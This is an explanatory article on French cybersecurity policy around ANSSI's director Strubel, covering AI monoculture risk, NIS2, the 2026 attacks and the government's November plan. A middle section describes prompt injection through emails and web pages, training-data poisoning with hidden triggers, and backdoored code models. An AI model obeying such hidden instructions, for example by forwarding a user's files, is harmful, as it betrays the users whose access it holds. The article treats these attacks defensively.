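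The same opinion gives less support to the October remark. ANSSI considers it probable that some of the cryptography protecting everyday digital services will become weaker, whether through quantum computers, better AI models, academic research or a combination of them. Strubel may not have had cryptography in mind in Monaco, where the discussion was about agents and attacks on organisations. In April he had listed AI and quantum-resistant cryptography as separate developments to watch. If AI provides a practical way to break a widely used scheme, attackers will be able to read or forge messages that nobody can today, and his remark will be wrong even in its most cautious sense.

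## How does he want AI systems secured, and where does AI rank beside NIS2?

Strubel wants organisations to build security into AI systems from the design stage, and his agency advises protecting them first of all as software. He has not called for a separate AI programme. In May 2026 he gave AI as the first reason to expect the cyber threat to worsen, but the remedies he listed were general, such as the EU's NIS2 directive and simpler government IT.

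### Why similar models could fail together

In one short paragraph of the Assemblée nationale transcript of 13 May, Strubel warned that AI does not yet come with the same security guarantees as conventional software, although people are deploying it widely and very fast. He said that spreading similar models everywhere could create "a form of monoculture", with structural weaknesses that might cause serious trouble only later.

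The term comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of identical ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten hospitals each depend on an AI model, and that any model has a 10% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. If the hospitals use ten unrelated models, an average of one hospital a year will have a flawed model, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If they share a single model, the average is the same, but all ten hospitals will have the flaw at once in about one year out of ten.

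A monoculture can therefore be dangerous even if it does not raise the average number of incidents, because responders who could help one hospital may be unable to help ten at once. The missing guarantees add to the problem, because nobody can check that a model is safe by reading through the vast set of numbers, produced by training, that determines its behaviour. With a conventional program, the maker can usually trace a flaw to particular lines of code, correct them and publish an update.

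Conventional computing is concentrated too, which has advantages because one repair can protect every user. Strubel made a similar case at the same hearing. He praised the ministries' shared network for bringing together scattered infrastructure and expertise, and he wants the state to harmonise its technical choices. This is compatible with his concern about concentration in AI if sharing a component improves security only when someone can check and repair it, since he doubts that anyone can do so with AI. But he did not draw this distinction or say how much variety would be enough. Ten different models might also share some flaws, because developers train them on much of the same text. His argument is a forecast, and he gave no example of a failure of this kind.

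### Hidden instructions and corrupted training data

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page that an AI assistant may later read. A language model receives both its user's request and the material it has to work on as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the rest. If the assistant follows the hidden instructions and forwards the user's files, it uses access that the user gave it. In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker steals a password or exploits a flaw in a program to do things the owner never authorised. This attack requires no break-in, and tools that look for malicious programs may find nothing.

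Hidden instructions are one of several attacks that alter the input to a system. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) calls this evasion and gives the example of a criminal who changes the details of a bank transfer so that an AI fraud detector does not flag it, without tampering with the detector itself. The same press release describes extraction, in which an attacker recovers confidential data, such as the formula of a vaccine, from a model.

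In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants false material in a model's training data, and may never touch the network of the organisation that later uses the model. ANSSI gives the example of a secure warehouse whose video surveillance system has learned to treat anyone wearing a certain colour as harmless. Updating the warehouse's computers would not help, because the fault is in what the model has learned. ANSSI added that such an attack would be particularly complex and need a great deal of preparation.

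A year later, ANSSI cited work by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that 250 malicious documents could be enough to poison a generative model, however much other data it was trained on. If the finding holds, developers cannot rely on adding more data to protect a model, although an attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. In February 2026, ANSSI knew of no poisoning incidents, but some may have gone unnoticed, since a poisoned model may behave normally until it receives the input the attacker chose.

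Some attacks combine old and new methods. According to the February review, attackers can publish a free code-writing model that installs a backdoor (a hidden way in) as soon as someone downloads it. They also exploit models' tendency to recommend software packages that do not exist, by publishing malicious packages under those names and waiting for programmers to install them.

The actual incidents in the review are more mundane. Between 2022 and 2023, criminals used password-stealing malware to take over more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts, which they resold. In June 2023, Samsung employees disclosed sensitive information about semiconductor technology by typing it into ChatGPT. Both cases fit the agency's February 2025 judgement that conventional attacks were still the most credible threat to AI systems. That judgement may be out of date, because many companies now give AI agents far more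 access to their systems than they did then.

### What ANSSI has done

ANSSI published security recommendations for generative AI in April 2024, aimed at public bodies and companies that deploy language models. According to the February 2026 review, one reason for such guidance is that an attacker who compromises an AI system can reach the data it handles and the systems connected to it, unless the organisation strictly separates that system from the rest of its network.

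For the Paris summit in February 2025, ANSSI produced a risk analysis that 19 international partners and five French institutions co-signed. It recommends that an organisation first work out what an AI system can reach and what would happen if it failed, and then decide how much protection the system needs. ANSSI also noted that attacks are difficult to investigate because it is hard to find out why a model has behaved unexpectedly. An organisation may suspect an attack and be unable to confirm or exclude it quickly, so it should be able to work without the AI component for a long time. This would limit the damage if many organisations lost the same model at once, though it would not prevent the loss, and it is probably the most useful answer the agency has given to Strubel's monoculture problem.

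On 11 February 2025 ANSSI also ran a crisis exercise, because it thought AI specialists and security specialists did not work together enough. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) records that 200 professionals of 20 nationalities worked through two scenarios in which attackers had compromised the AI supply chain, meaning the data, models and software that go into a system. Participants recommended testing models with hidden instructions, trying out a limited version before a large deployment and keeping records of the model's decisions. They also wanted public security alerts that data scientists could understand. The recommendations do not bind the participants or the organisers.

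Strubel's clearest personal statement of how he wants AI secured is his comment on the summit in the agency's press release. He said the two groups of experts needed to assess AI's risks and opportunities together, "far from the merchants of fear and the merchants of dreams", and to build security into AI products from the design stage.

Evaluation is less advanced. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported on 25 August that ANSSI, facing heavy demand to assess products containing AI, had launched a tender for a second opinion on how it planned to evaluate them. Asking for outside criticism is sensible, but the tender suggests that the agency was still settling its method eighteen months after the summit. It can already offer stronger assurance for conventional products. Strubel told the deputies that France's digital identity service had been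 certified at the highest European level. Buyers will not get the guarantees that he says are missing until evaluators can do something comparable for AI.

### The coordinated attack

Strubel's second reason for expecting worse is the strategic review's scenario, in which states, criminals and hacktivists attack together and overwhelm responders. He told deputies that sabotage, disinformation and traditional organised crime could accompany the cyberattacks, all below the threshold of open conflict.

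He pointed to Poland, which had reported a synchronised attack on 29 December 2025 against a thermal power station and about thirty points connecting renewable energy to its electricity grid. Poland attributed the attack to Russia. He also warned that spying and sabotage require the same technical abilities and differ only in intention, so a state that is spying on a network could later disrupt it.

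He presented AI and the coordinated attack as separate reasons, but they reinforce each other. Attacking many targets at once takes many skilled people, and AI reduces the work each target requires. An attacker who wanted to overwhelm responders could also exploit a flaw in a widely used model. The same measures would help in both cases, which is one argument for general remedies.

### Would the general remedies stop AI-assisted attacks?

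Most of the measures Strubel listed in May would help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Two-factor authentication, which ministries are still introducing, makes a stolen password much less useful, whether a person or an AI wrote the message that obtained it. The state runs thousands of applications on very different technologies, and if it had fewer, its staff would have fewer flaws to repair. Crisis exercises shorten recovery. The largest, REMPAR25, trained nearly 1,300 organisations at the same time in September 2025.

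Architectures that tolerate unpatched flaws are probably the most important of these against AI. An organisation can divide its network so that a flaw in one part does not give attackers access to the others, which gives it time to patch the flaw. It needs that time more as attackers get faster at exploiting new flaws.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is an EU regulation that sets security requirements for makers of digital products. Strubel said it would end the sale and installation of connected equipment with default passwords, like those that had left small hydroelectric plants open to anyone. The deputy Antoine Valentin said it would take effect on 11 September 2026. But in the version the EU adopted in 2024, only the duty to report exploited flaws and serious incidents starts on that date. The design requirements follow in December 2027 and will not force the replacement of equipment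 already in use.

Valentin pressed Strubel on the delay. He cited ANSSI's own finding that, at the end of 2025, more than 6,200 systems still had vulnerabilities known since 2023 or 2024, and asked whether the French model was still tenable. Strubel answered that France should first apply the measures it already had or was about to adopt, and that it did not need further structural changes at this stage.

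That is a reasonable answer if AI mainly multiplies familiar attacks, because known flaws are a more urgent problem than new ones for organisations that leave them open for two years. But whether it remains reasonable depends on how quickly AI improves. In the British tests, models went from beating a small, weakly defended network to beating a hardened one in about eight months, while most of these remedies will take years.

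### NIS2 and the Résilience bill

Strubel expects about 20,000 organisations in France to be subject to cybersecurity rules under NIS2. *Cybersécurité* (2026), from the parliamentary television channel LCP, gives a lower figure of 15,000 to 18,000, up from 500.

ANSSI would also gain stronger powers. At present it can refer a case to a judge, who may impose criminal penalties. Under the new rules, an independent commission could impose administrative penalties, which Strubel expects to be faster and more effective. *Projet de loi NIS 2* (Loupia, 2026) reports that ANSSI could also force an organisation such as a hospital or electricity supplier to warn its users of an attack, or could announce the attack itself.

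Inspections would still reach only a few organisations. At fifty audits a year, ANSSI would need 400 years to visit all 20,000 once, so compliance will depend mostly on private auditors and organisations' fear of penalties. Strubel does not want to impose heavy duties on very small businesses or individuals. He hopes insurers and banks will persuade them to improve their security.

The Résilience bill, which would write NIS2 into French law, is more than two years late. EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to adopt the rules, and France now faces a case before the EU's Court of Justice over the delay. The Senate passed the bill in 2025 (Carbonnet, 2026, *Attaque contre des frigos de supermarchés*). After a special committee of the National Assembly approved it, the bill waited more than a year.

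A dispute over encryption caused part of the delay. Clubic reported in June that demands for special access to encrypted messages were slowing the bill, and its headline quotes Strubel's view that "the choice will be political". On 6 October 2026, the day before the debate was due to begin, the Assembly postponed it again. Boero (2026), in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France*, blamed a crowded agenda and the encryption dispute. According to La Lettre, French makers of network detection equipment saw the bill as their last chance to block a regulatory change that Strubel seemed to support and that would reopen their market to American products.

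The bill finally reached the floor in November, helped by the expected rejection of the revenue part of the budget, which would free time for it, according to LCP's *Comment le rejet du budget 2027 pourrait débloquer l'examen d'une loi* (2026). Deputies passed it on 17 November by 464 votes to 64. In early December it is still not law, because deputies and senators have to agree on a common version. Even then, organisations will comply gradually, with a target of the end of 2028, according to Musset's *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations* (2026). That is more than four years after the EU's deadline.

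### The attacks of 2026

The year's attacks put pressure on Strubel's agency, mostly over basic security. Clubic attributed the April breach at ANTS, the identity-documents agency, to a basic flaw and put the number of people affected at 19 million. At the May hearing, the deputy Patricia Lemoine said that an expert claimed to have reported two critical flaws to ANTS well before the attack, and that one was still open a week after it. Strubel replied that finding flaws is less difficult than correcting them, which requires better control of the state's systems.

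The press article published on the morning of that hearing quoted anonymous criticism that ANSSI no longer fulfilled its missions and had become too administrative. Strubel rejected this. He said that if there were really a conflict with the prime minister, the state would quickly resolve it by replacing the agency's director general. He also defended his staff, who often give up evenings, weekends and holidays to deal with incidents.

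Over the summer, a large amount of data was stolen from the tax authority, and many other public bodies were attacked. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : Sébastien Lecornu donne 15 jours aux ministres* reported that the prime minister gave his ministers two weeks to act. In mid-September, attackers stole the contact details of 22 million people from a subsidiary of La Poste, the postal service. In October, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Une faille notée 10 sur 10 piège les gendarmes français* that a flaw with the maximum severity score had also affected ANSSI.

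Also in October, attackers changed the temperature settings of refrigeration equipment in a cyberattack that affected several hundred supermarkets. On 9 November, France blamed Iran for the attack. In the coordinated scenario, Strubel had expected states to concentrate on the most critical infrastructure and criminals to hit everyday services. If France is right, a state chose an everyday target, which gives some support to his wish to extend security duties far beyond a few hundred vital operators.

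These events also support his decision not to put AI first. At the Assises in October, Clapaud (2026), in *Assises de la sécurité 2026*, concluded from the recent data thefts that the profession needed to return to basics. When Lecornu presented the government's plan on 19 November, he said that AI accelerates and multiplies attacks. But when he described the tax and refrigeration attacks, he did not say that AI had played a part in either, according to the transcript in info.gouv.fr's *Cybersécurité : l'État renforce la protection des Français* (2026).

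### The November plan and its AI money

The plan's three priorities are the state's systems and citizens' data, essential services, and French security technology. From 2027 each ministry must spend at least 5% of its digital budget on cybersecurity, and the government wants 10% by 2030. Lecornu admitted that for years ministries had been more tempted to spend a euro on a new application than on protection.

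The plan also includes €200 million, most of which will go towards detecting attacks, finding flaws and automating defences, according to Xinhua's *La France va investir 200 millions d'euros pour renforcer sa souveraineté numérique* (2026). Other uses include securing software development in the age of AI, quantum-resistant encryption and protecting future telecoms networks. A summary of Boero's article labels the money as "for AI", which is too narrow. Libnanews' *Cybersécurité : la France renforce son plan de protection* (2026) reported that the France 2030 investment programme had already set the money aside.

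Automated defence could help with the speed of AI-assisted attacks, which the slower legal remedies do not address. Money for finding flaws may help less. Strubel complained in May that organisations cannot correct the flaws they already know about, and better detection will add to this backlog unless the government also pays for repairs.

### The post-quantum migration

Organisations must also replace the encryption that a future quantum computer could break. They cannot safely wait until such a machine exists, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it later. Strubel's agency is aiming for full compliance by 2035, according to Clubic's June interview. The attacks on cryptography that AI has found are another reason not to delay.

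Replacing old encryption competes with NIS2 and AI security for the same specialists and budgets. In May, Strubel named both AI and the quantum computer as subjects that need thorough work now, and warned that immediate emergencies must not overshadow them. The software inventory that he says France lacks would help with both, because an organisation needs one before it can replace old encryption or find out which of its services rely on the same AI model.
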